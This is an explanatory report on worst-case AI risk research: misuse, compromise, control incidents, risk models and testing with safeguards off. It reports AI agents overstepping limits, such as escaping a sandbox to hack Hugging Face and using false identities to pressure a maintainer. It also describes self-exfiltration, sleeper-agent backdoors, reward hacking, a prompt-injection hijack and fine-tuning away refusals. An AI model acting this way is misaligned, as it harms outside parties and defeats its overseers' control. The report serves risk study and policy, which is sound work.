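# Worst-case research on misused and compromised AI systems, and what it draws from industry experience

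## Misuse, compromise and uninstructed action: what is studied and by whom

Worst-case research on AI is the study of how AI systems could cause disasters, how likely those disasters are and how large they would be. Much of it concerns harm that people cause deliberately, either by misusing a system they have access to or by stealing, altering or hijacking someone else's. The research covers frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and AI agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Government institutes, universities and think tanks do most of the research. AI companies and security firms hold most of the evidence on what attackers and agents do in practice, and nearly all of it comes from events much smaller than the ones the researchers worry about.

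In August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies warned that attackers were scouting Siemens S7 controllers, small computers that run industrial machinery, with AI-generated exploitation scripts. The attackers disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). This is misuse, because the AI produced what its users wanted and they intended to do harm with it.

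Two months later OpenCode, a company whose coding agent works with other companies' models, told some users of its hosted service that their access keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers had leaked. The leak began on 17 October and affected 1.4% of users, some of whom reported unauthorised charges ranging from a few hundred dollars to $1,700 in a single night. This was a form of compromise, because somebody had taken over other people's access. The figures should be read with some caution, since they come from Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article that the security vendor BeyondTrust sponsored.

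In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, as Help Net Security's *Who will be the Stanislav Petrov in your organization?* (2026) recounts. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in an environment that should have had no internet connection, but they escaped from it, got online and carried out the attack without any human telling them to. US agencies now call such an event a control incident.

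### What the three terms mean

Misuse means that a person with access to an AI system uses it to cause harm. Compromise means that an adversary steals, alters or hijacks an AI system that belongs to or serves someone else. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that are outside its limits and that neither its operator (whoever runs the agent) nor an adversary told it to take. The three categories differ in who gave the instruction, if anyone, and whether that person first had to take the system, or access to it, from somebody else.

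These terms are recent, and practitioners do not use them uniformly. Gerard Johansen, who teaches incident response, wrote in his slides for an early 2026 talk that AI incidents have "no real concrete definition" (Antisyphon, 2026). His own classification is close to the one above. Antisyphon Training's chapter list divides the talk into "threat actor use", "GenAI targeting" and "internally generated" incidents. An older scheme, from a 2021 white paper reproduced by In-Q-Tel (2026), has only two categories, intentional and unintentional failures. Its examples of intentional failure are all attacks on the model, such as backdoors, poisoned training data and model extraction, so it has no obvious place for a criminal who simply asks a working model for help. Alex Nelson, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts events by the part AI plays.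 *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists AI as a victim or target, and also as a deceiver that may serve the attacker (better phishing messages) or the defender (a decoy system).

"Loss of control" is a looser phrase than "control incident", and the two are easy to confuse. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence systems, distinguishes between an incorrect recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed attempt to intervene and a system that nobody can bring back under control. All but the first are control incidents. Most control incidents that companies and governments have disclosed ended when somebody stopped the agent, so they are evidence that agents take unauthorised actions but only weak evidence that agents escape control permanently.

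### The American definition of October 2026

The official US definition of a control incident dates from 16 October 2026 and appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). This set of ten voluntary practices comes from NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, and CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The text uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write "AI", because a recent executive order requires executive agencies to use that term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov.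 The term therefore doesn't indicate how intelligent a system is.

In this text, an SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these measures to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. An incident may stay entirely within the operator's own network and harm no one outside it, and it may happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use.

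A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. One example would be a tester discovering that an agent's supposedly sealed environment has an open route to the internet, and closing it before the agent finds it. If the agent had used the route, the label would depend on whether its action was significant, and the agencies leave much of that to judgement. They recommend that organisations set their own severity scores, and they list a common scale as future work.

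The agencies also compare the new term with the statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, which is, in short, an event that unlawfully endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates security rules. Under that definition the system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both. The Hugging Face break-in was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. Other control incidents involve no hacking. For example, an agent might move physical machinery, write to outsiders or make a payment without authorisation.

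Whether an event counts as a control incident depends mostly on whether the agent's action was uninstructed. An attacker can plant instructions in text that an agent will read, which is a prompt injection, or train a hidden trigger into a model, which is a backdoor. NIST, NSA and CISA consider the agent's resulting actions instructed, because an adversary directed them, and so do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review reduce the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

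This line has critics. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga calls the exclusion of hijacked and backdoored agents a blind spot. He also objects that the practices do not address the victims he lists, because none of them was training or testing such an agent when it was hit. According to Lebanon24's summary, BeyondTrust's expert makes the more practical objection that, during an incident, investigators usually do not know why the agent acted. They have an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions, and the distinction between instructed and uninstructed action does not help them yet.

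The practical complaint seems right about the first hours, when responders can cut off the agent's credentials without settling the cause. It seems wrong about the weeks after, when somebody has to settle it, because a control incident calls for changes to training, instructions or containment, while a hijacking means there is an attacker to find and shut out. The blind spot is partly a division of labour. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its general incident-response guide with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The plan follows the division in a workshop report that NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced in November, which puts attacks on AI systems in one group and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended action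 in another. A researcher who adds up "AI incidents" from several official sources has to check what each one counts.

### Four hard cases

If a criminal buys one of the leaked OpenCode keys and has a model write malware with it, the theft of the key is a compromise, since the account now serves someone other than its holder. The malware is misuse, because the criminal has access to the model and the definition does not require that he got it honestly. It is not a control incident, because he told the model what to do. The model is unchanged, and its safeguards (the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans) still apply. The key can be cancelled, but only at the company that issued it and by an account holder who may not know of the leak. A stolen key gives the criminal roughly what a subscription would, plus the use of someone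 else's name and money, so anyone who adds the full compromise risk to the misuse risk is counting the same malware twice.

Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is also a compromise, and a later attack using them is also misuse. This case differs because anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. The developer can neither ban the attacker nor see what he asks, and the attacker can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The thief and the attacker may also be different people. The closest precedent involves software exploits. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) recall that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked powerful NSA exploits in April 2017, and that within two months other actors had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that did enormous damage.

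The research organisation RAND has a scale that helps to distinguish those who steal a model's weights from those who use them in an attack. It grades attack operations by operational capacity, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of leading states). Stealing well-guarded weights might take an operation near the top of the scale, but once the weights are public, someone at OC1 can download them. A risk estimate that assigns the same skill level to the thief and the attacker will therefore be wrong about one of them.

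A web page can also hijack an agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotels, and one page contains an instruction, in text too faint for a human to notice, to forward the user's email to a stranger. If the agent complies, the user sees what looks like an uninstructed action. Under the American definition, however, the action was instructed, so it counts as a compromise, and the adversary is the person who wrote the hidden text.

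Two variants are hard to classify. In one, the agent forwards the messages as the attacker asked, but also deletes them, which the attacker did not ask for. NIST, NSA and CISA say only that injected actions are not the *primary* cause of a control incident, which seems to leave room for events with both elements. In the other, the page's author means no harm. An installation guide instructs human readers to switch off a security setting, and an agent that opened the page only to look up a version number does so. Neither an operator nor an adversary directed that action, so under a literal reading of the definition it is a control incident. Mechanically, however, the failure is the same as in the hijacking, because in both cases the agent treated something it was reading as an order.

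The fourth case is an agent that breaks a rule nobody stated. The agencies cover it with the word "implicit", because no operator can write down everything an agent should leave alone. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* distinguishes an account's permission to use a tool from the uses that the task authorises. A research agent may be allowed to inspect code but not to contact its maintainer, and a purchasing agent may be allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, encountered such a case in July 2026, when agents in 10 of 122 test runs took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The lack of an instruction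 about false identities does not make using them acceptable.

"Implicit" can also be stretched too far, because with hindsight nearly any unwelcome result breaches some policy the operator would have written if he had thought of it. The Mitiga co-founder describes a harder example in TechRadar. In some of Anthropic's tests, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. An agent that attacks a real company under those instructions has arguably followed its orders. Anthropic certainly had a policy against attacking real companies, so whether the action was uninstructed depends on whether one reads the instruction literally or by its purpose. The agencies' examples of control incidents include the exploitation of "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error", which suggests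 that an event still counts when somebody else's mistake made it possible. They also recommend that operators tell agents clearly what the task covers and what is off limits. This makes some implicit rules explicit and the remaining incidents much easier to interpret, though it will not remove the problem.

### When compromise and misalignment look alike

Suppose copies of a model's weights leave a company's servers through an internal AI agent's account. The log could be identical whether an outsider hijacked the agent or the agent copied out the weights unprompted, which researchers call self-exfiltration.

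In *Off Target* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses "misalignment" to mean that a system pursues objectives other than those its makers intended. It observes that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same tools can detect and contain both. Misalignment differs in that it needs no adversary, since it can arise from training alone, and it may get worse as the system gets more capable, because a system that has learned the wrong objective becomes better at reaching it.

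CNAS describes two ways in which training can go wrong. In one, the system learns to earn the reward without doing the task. Human judges watching through a camera trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, but the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. In the other, the reward is correct but the training conditions do not distinguish the intended goal from something that always accompanies it. Experimenters trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. Neither failure involved an attacker, and checks run only under training conditions would have missed both.

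Deliberate tampering can survive testing too. Anthropic's researchers trained "sleeper agent" models that behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared and then did harm. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour persisted through further safety training. If tests of a finished model can miss a backdoor that the experimenters know is there, they can presumably also miss a bad objective that nobody planted. CNAS concludes that high-stakes uses require knowing what happened during training and that testing outputs is not enough.

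Records from deployed systems have the same weakness. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in NIST's workshop warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised agent actions. They added that investigators often cannot reproduce an incident, because an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions. Some of the causes recorded in any incident database will therefore be guesses.

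Research on misuse and compromise also has to consider control incidents, because an agent that breaks out of a test environment unprompted shows skills that an attacker could have directed. Such an incident is evidence about misuse only insofar as it shows capability. It does not show that attackers have the access, patience or desire to direct those skills.

### Threat models and risk models

Researchers build threat models to explain how an AI agent's capabilities could lead to a disaster. The term causes confusion because cybersecurity professionals and AI policy researchers use it differently. Halstead and Righetti note that in cybersecurity, a threat model typically describes the adversaries, attack paths and defences relevant to a given target. They themselves use the term in much the same sense as "risk model", for a step-by-step explanation of how something an AI can do would end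 in harm, with some idea of how much harm and how probable it is. A security engineer asked for the threat model of a frontier model may therefore treat the AI as the target, and list the people who would like to steal it and the defences against them. An AI policy researcher may instead describe how criminals could use the AI as a tool to write a computer worm.

A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause harm, by which steps and against which defences. A risk model adds estimates of how often the harm would occur and how large it would be. Halstead and Righetti's work is a risk model. They ask which attackers could build a data-destroying worm, which of those attackers would want to, and how much damage it would do, and they give numerical estimates for each. They also say that few such models have been published for AI and cyberattacks, which makes it hard to tell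 what a good or bad test result implies for safety.

UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes how the institute turns threat models into tests. For cyber misuse, it works with government security specialists to identify scenarios that could do significant harm. It then defines the capabilities a model would need for each scenario and tries to establish how much expertise a person would need to get those capabilities out of the model, before building evaluations. For autonomous systems, it borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, including fault tree analysis, which starts from an unwanted outcome and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it.

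A threat model has to specify the attacker's skill to show whether a safeguard is adequate. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters how far deployment safeguards, such as refusals and access only through the developer's own service, would reduce the risk from worms. Respondents expected the safeguards to affect mainly lower-skilled actors and thought more sophisticated ones could probably get around them. In RAND's terms, a filter that works well against OC1 attackers may do very little against OC4 or OC5 attackers.

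### Who studies this and who holds the records

UK AISI, established in November 2023, describes itself as the largest government team working on AI safety and security. It studies cyber misuse, criminal misuse, dual-use science and autonomous systems, and tests models before and after release. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of NIST and was called CAISI until 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it evaluates cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers, and looks for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversary countries' AI systems. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that CAISSI had added agreements with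 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI by June 2026.

Outside government, RAND studies who could steal model weights and what it would take to stop them. Halstead and Righetti work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit whose researchers focus on the security implications of frontier AI. SaferAI, a French non-profit, builds quantitative risk models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a report in January 2026 on backdoors and "secret loyalties", which are hidden allegiances that someone has trained into a model.

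AI companies see much more of what happens on AI services day to day than these bodies do, because they hold the accounts, the prompts and the records of what their agents did. Google's Threat Intelligence Group tracks state and criminal hackers across many networks, and security firms see the malware and logs that attackers leave on customers' machines. Even the records of a single incident may be split between organisations. When a business uses an agent that a vendor hosts, the vendor has the record of the agent's steps while the business has the logs of the systems the agent touched, as the Mitiga co-founder points out in TechRadar. UK AISI lists analysing usage data on criminal prompts among its future objectives, and expects to do so in partnership with AI developers and the police.

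## What counts as a worst case

"Worst case" has three meanings in this research, and people can argue for a long time without noticing that they mean different things by it. It can mean the largest harm anyone can conceive of, however unlikely, or the worst outcome that is still plausible. It can also mean an assumption inside a test or a model, such as that the attacker has already removed the AI system's refusals. Such an assumption sets the conditions of the test but doesn't imply that a disaster would happen under them.

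### Conceivable and plausible disasters

OpenAI began with the broadest meaning. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the 2023 version of its rules for dangerous capabilities, covered any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. It expressly included threats to humanity's survival (existential risk). Similarly, the non-profit Center for AI Safety argues in *AI is Assisting Cyberattacks* that AIs able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish on their own could be a new superweapon, with harms comparable to those of nuclear weapons.

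Harm on this scale is hard to quantify because nothing like it has happened. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) bases dollar figures on past disasters. For one scenario, it averages two existing estimates of what COVID-19 cost. For another, in which an AI embeds itself in firmware and backups and resists removal, it calculates what Hurricane Sandy and Hurricane Maria would each have cost if they had struck the whole of the United States. Maria did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, or 87% of the territory's GDP. Extrapolating from one island to a continental economy is a very large step, and a reader who sees only the final figure could easily take it for more than a rough idea of scale.

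Insurers need a second, narrower meaning of "worst case", which is a severe event that is unlikely but possible. In a scenario that the University of Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies developed and Lloyd's of London published in 2015, malware destroys dozens of generating units and leaves 93 million Americans without power for weeks. Power Magazine's *Cyber Attack on U.S. Grid Could Destroy Dozens of Plants, Cost Billions* puts the damage at nearly $250 billion and describes the attack as remote but possible.

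OpenAI has since moved towards it as well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the 2025 revision counts a capability as a relevant risk only if the danger meets all five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. This excludes far-fetched dangers, but also any danger that nobody has yet found a way to measure, however severe.

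### Where law and companies draw the line

A rule about plausible disasters also has to specify how much harm qualifies. California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

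The California definition also requires the model to do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

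On a plain reading, the condition about human oversight excludes some serious misuse. If a criminal has a model write a computer worm, checks the code and releases it himself, the attack falls outside the definition even if the worm does $20 billion of damage, because a human supervised it. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from sources other than AI models. Stealing a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" under the law only if it results in death or bodily injury.

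OpenAI sets a far higher threshold in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards cover many smaller harms too. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose definition of systemic risk follows the wording of the Californian law (foreseeable and material risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment"). OpenAI (2026) presented the new document as an explanation of how its practices fit the new legal requirements, with the Preparedness Framework still the foundation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the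 Preparedness Framework in August.

The other two leading developers give no figure for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's threshold, which a model reaches when it gives enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. In an earlier version, Anthropic described the worrying capability and said the exact threshold was not yet clear. It dropped the category from the new version without settling the threshold.

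A $1 billion threshold is close to what large ordinary incidents already cost. CSIS's *Who Pays?* reports that a single data breach cost the credit firm Equifax $221.5 million in the short term, between $575 million and $700 million to settle legal claims, and $1 billion or more for court-ordered security improvements. The total is about $1.8 billion or more, though a court might not count all of it as property loss. No cyberattack so far would meet a threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

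It also matters whether one counts single incidents or yearly totals. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised that total by a tenth through thousands of extra frauds and ransom demands, it would add $50 billion a year in harm, even if no single incident came near the Californian threshold. Anterola and colleagues therefore prefer to set thresholds by expected annual harm, which combines how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and how much harm each successful attack does.

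### The $100 billion blackout

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines whether one much-feared scenario is useful for assessing AI risk. The scenario is an AI-enabled cyberattack on the US grid that does $100 billion of economic damage. GovAI estimates that causing this much damage would require blacking out around 100 million people for roughly a week, at $1,000 per person affected. The disruption would be four orders of magnitude greater than in any grid cyberattack on record.

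In December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of Ukrainian electricity distributors for around three hours. If each customer represents two or three people, the blackout caused, by a rough calculation, a little under two million person-hours without power. The American scenario comes to nearly 17 billion, or about 10,000 times as many.

GovAI analyses two pathways. In one, the attackers physically damage critical grid equipment, so that the power stays off until somebody repairs or replaces it. In the other, they trigger a cascading blackout, in which each failure overloads parts of the grid that are still running. Operators will start restoring power at once, so the attackers then have to keep thwarting them for days to sustain the blackout.

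In both pathways, operational capacity seems to be what holds attackers back, because they would have to coordinate many different capabilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Neither pathway turned out to have a single narrow technical step that is hard enough to keep most attackers out. An older report by the Council on Foreign Relations similarly concluded that a major grid attack would need months of planning, significant resources and a team with broad expertise, which makes hostile states the principal threat. This makes tests harder to design, because an evaluator could check whether a model can do one hard step but has no obvious way to test for the ability to run a campaign against a hundred utilities.

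GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly mitigations aimed specifically at it. Its reasons depend on the attacker. An AI system that enabled lower-skilled attackers to do this much damage to the grid would probably pose more serious risks in other domains, so its developer would have stronger reasons than the grid to act. The top-tier states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but the prospect of retaliation or escalation appears to restrain them outside active conflict. It is therefore unclear how much the risk would rise if AI made the attack easier.

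Attacks causing $10 billion in damage look qualitatively easier, and GovAI thinks they may provide more useful thresholds. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* puts the cost of the NotPetya worm at more than $10 billion, though that damage was not to a power grid. A state may also prefer a smaller attack even if it could carry out a $100 billion one. In one scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a leading state's hackers (OC4 on RAND's scale) break into a large American utility and cut power to about a million customers. They want to inflict billions of dollars in losses and shake public confidence without making retaliation certain.

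GovAI's argument seems strong for states in peacetime and weaker elsewhere. It excludes active conflict, when a state would be least afraid of escalation. Groups of AI agents might also become good at coordinating many tasks at once, which would loosen the constraint of operational capacity for everyone. This is close to what the Center for AI Safety fears. GovAI can reply that such agents would be alarming for other reasons first. That supports choosing a different trigger, but it is no reason to think the blackout impossible, and GovAI itself still finds the scenario useful for understanding risks to infrastructure. According to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), the US had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, but a senior energy official warned that the grid's expansion was giving adversaries more to attack.

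### Why researchers test with the safeguards off

The third meaning of "worst case" is used in testing, where many evaluators switch off or remove a model's safeguards before measuring what it can do.

1. Safeguards fail. Determined attackers can trick a model out of its refusals, or train the refusals away if they have the weights.
2. Weights leak, and some developers publish them on purpose. Either way, the copies are beyond the developer's control.
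3. Over a model's lifetime, then, some attackers may get everything the model is able to do, including what its developer tried to hold back.
4. A test without safeguards, in which skilled people try hard to bring out the model's abilities, gives an approximate ceiling on that help.
5. If the ceiling is below the level that would be dangerous, nobody needs to know how good the safeguards are. If it is above, the developer learns how much the safeguards have to prevent.

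So the evaluator should measure the ceiling first.

The evidence for the first premise is good. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's researchers trained an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, until it refused almost no unsafe requests, and that the model kept its abilities on general benchmarks. The second premise is certain for open-weight models and depends on security for the rest. The fourth is the weakest, because testers can miss abilities that a cleverer attacker would find later.

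Critics object that ceilings overstate the real risk, and that a frightening test result may correspond to very little actual harm. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Critics argue that few criminals have all of these, and that even an attacker who does must still want to cause a disaster, choose a target and carry out the parts of the plan that no model can do.

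Defenders can accept nearly all of this. An engineer can work out the greatest load a bridge might bear without predicting tomorrow's traffic. A low ceiling is reassuring because the assumptions favoured the attacker, while a high ceiling is only one input to a risk estimate. The objection is stronger when a rule depends on the ceiling alone. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm, so the same model can reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

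Testers also have to consider plausibility when they decide which attackers to imitate, and none of them test against an attacker with unlimited money and time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for testing "a reasonable range of ways" in which a malicious party could feasibly modify an open-weight model.

### What OpenAI found in 2025, and what has changed

Before releasing the larger of these two models, gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues made it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. On average, it performed below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below "High", the level at which its framework requires special safeguards. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that the modified model did not reach High in either field.

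The modification substantially improved the model's performance in biology, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The modified model beat o3 by one point on one internal test but did worse than o3 on the others, and it scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

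The extra effort achieved little in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model must chain many steps together, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

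These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues didn't modify the rival open models in the same way, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do. They concede that they may also have underestimated what their own model could do. They warn against looking only at marginal risk, the risk that one release adds to what is already available. A series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could make open models dangerous without any single release seeming to add much risk.

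In August 2025, every model that Wallace and colleagues had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity, though they expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Thirteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model had reached "Critical", the level above High. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every step. OpenAI hasn't released Astra's weights, so this doesn't show that the 2025 release was a mistake. But OpenAI can't argue that Astra would be safe in attackers' hands because its capabilities are too low. Its safety now depends on safeguards and on the security of the weights.

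### What a tabletop exercise can show

Researchers use tabletop exercises to study how a government would behave in a disaster, which capability tests can't measure. In these exercises, people play officials and talk their way through an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025.

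Each run lasted two hours. The participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents' motive is unknown, and they are spreading through systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories.

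The first turn may not count as a catastrophe under California's law. With 26 deaths, it would qualify only if enough people were also seriously injured to reach the threshold of 50, or if property damage passed $1 billion. The players nevertheless ended up discussing war with China.

The players' preferred response depended above all on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to respond assertively, including by pre-empting Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so players in every run asked for faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for steps that would make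 sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

Players in all four runs wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines but doubted that the government could do it. They asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure and for officials to set up a channel to Beijing before any crisis. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the response.

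An exercise like this is good at revealing what decision-makers don't know and where their options conflict. The problem of attribution, for example, came up in every run, though the designers didn't tell anyone how to respond. The exercise can't show how likely the scenario is or whether agents could really spread that way, because the designers scripted both. RAND's team acknowledges that it chose to emphasize the risk of losing control. The exercise also can't show whether the capabilities the players asked for would work, since nobody had to build or use them.

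The sample was also small. RAND's participant table adds up to 50 people, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. The third run had nine junior analysts, two senior analysts and one current or former official, so it is weaker evidence of how a real committee would behave than the fourth run, where all eleven players had government experience. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs. They plan further rounds in which some players may be able to trace the attack quickly, which would allow a comparison with the groups that had to guess.

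## How a scenario becomes an estimate of risk

Researchers need a risk model rather than a tabletop exercise to compare one disaster scenario with another, or with a legal threshold. In December 2025, SaferAI and its co-authors published one of the first systematic attempts to build such models for AI-enabled cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of attack, including the one on a large American utility mentioned earlier.

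The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
2. Build a risk model of each scenario by breaking it into factors that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline risk, which is the risk that would exist if attackers had no useful help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its scores on standard tests.
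5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI with a given score. The increase is the uplift.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the harm to expect in a year.

In the first step, Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and attack. They narrowed these down by asking which had happened often, which were realistic and where AI seemed likely to help.

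### Four factors and a multiplication

All nine risk models use the same formula:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In a hypothetical example, ten groups each attempt an attack twice a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success does $100 million of damage. Twenty attempts produce one success a year on average, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. Now suppose AI increases all four factors.

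| Factor (invented figures) | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 28% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 28% |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 32% |
| Damage per success | $100 million | $120 million | 1.2 | 12% |
| **Expected yearly harm** | **$100 million** | **$432 million** | **4.3** | **100%** |

None of the factors doubled, but the harm rose 4.3-fold because the ratios multiply. This also makes it hard to divide the extra $332 million among the factors, since the amount each one adds depends on the order in which they are applied. The increase in damage per success adds $20 million if applied first and $72 million if applied last. The shares in the last column don't depend on the order because they use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A factor that rose 1.5-fold has a share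 of log 1.5 / log 4.32, or about 28%. SaferAI's team divides the changes in its nine models in the same way, using Shapley values, a technique from game theory for sharing out a joint result.

Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts because AI could raise the first by drawing new people into crime and the second by letting existing criminals work faster. They multiply the two ratios to get what they call volume uplift, which is 2.25 in the invented example. Efficacy uplift is the ratio for the probability of success, which is 1.6 in the same example.

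The formula gives an average, which is a serious limitation for studying worst cases. An expected harm of $100 million a year could mean a $100 million attack every year or a $10 billion attack once a century. The team acknowledges that damage per attack probably has a "fat tail", meaning that rare, enormous losses make up much of the average. It also acknowledges that experts find such losses hard to estimate, and suggests modelling them separately. It notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount.

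### A ransomware attack in nine steps

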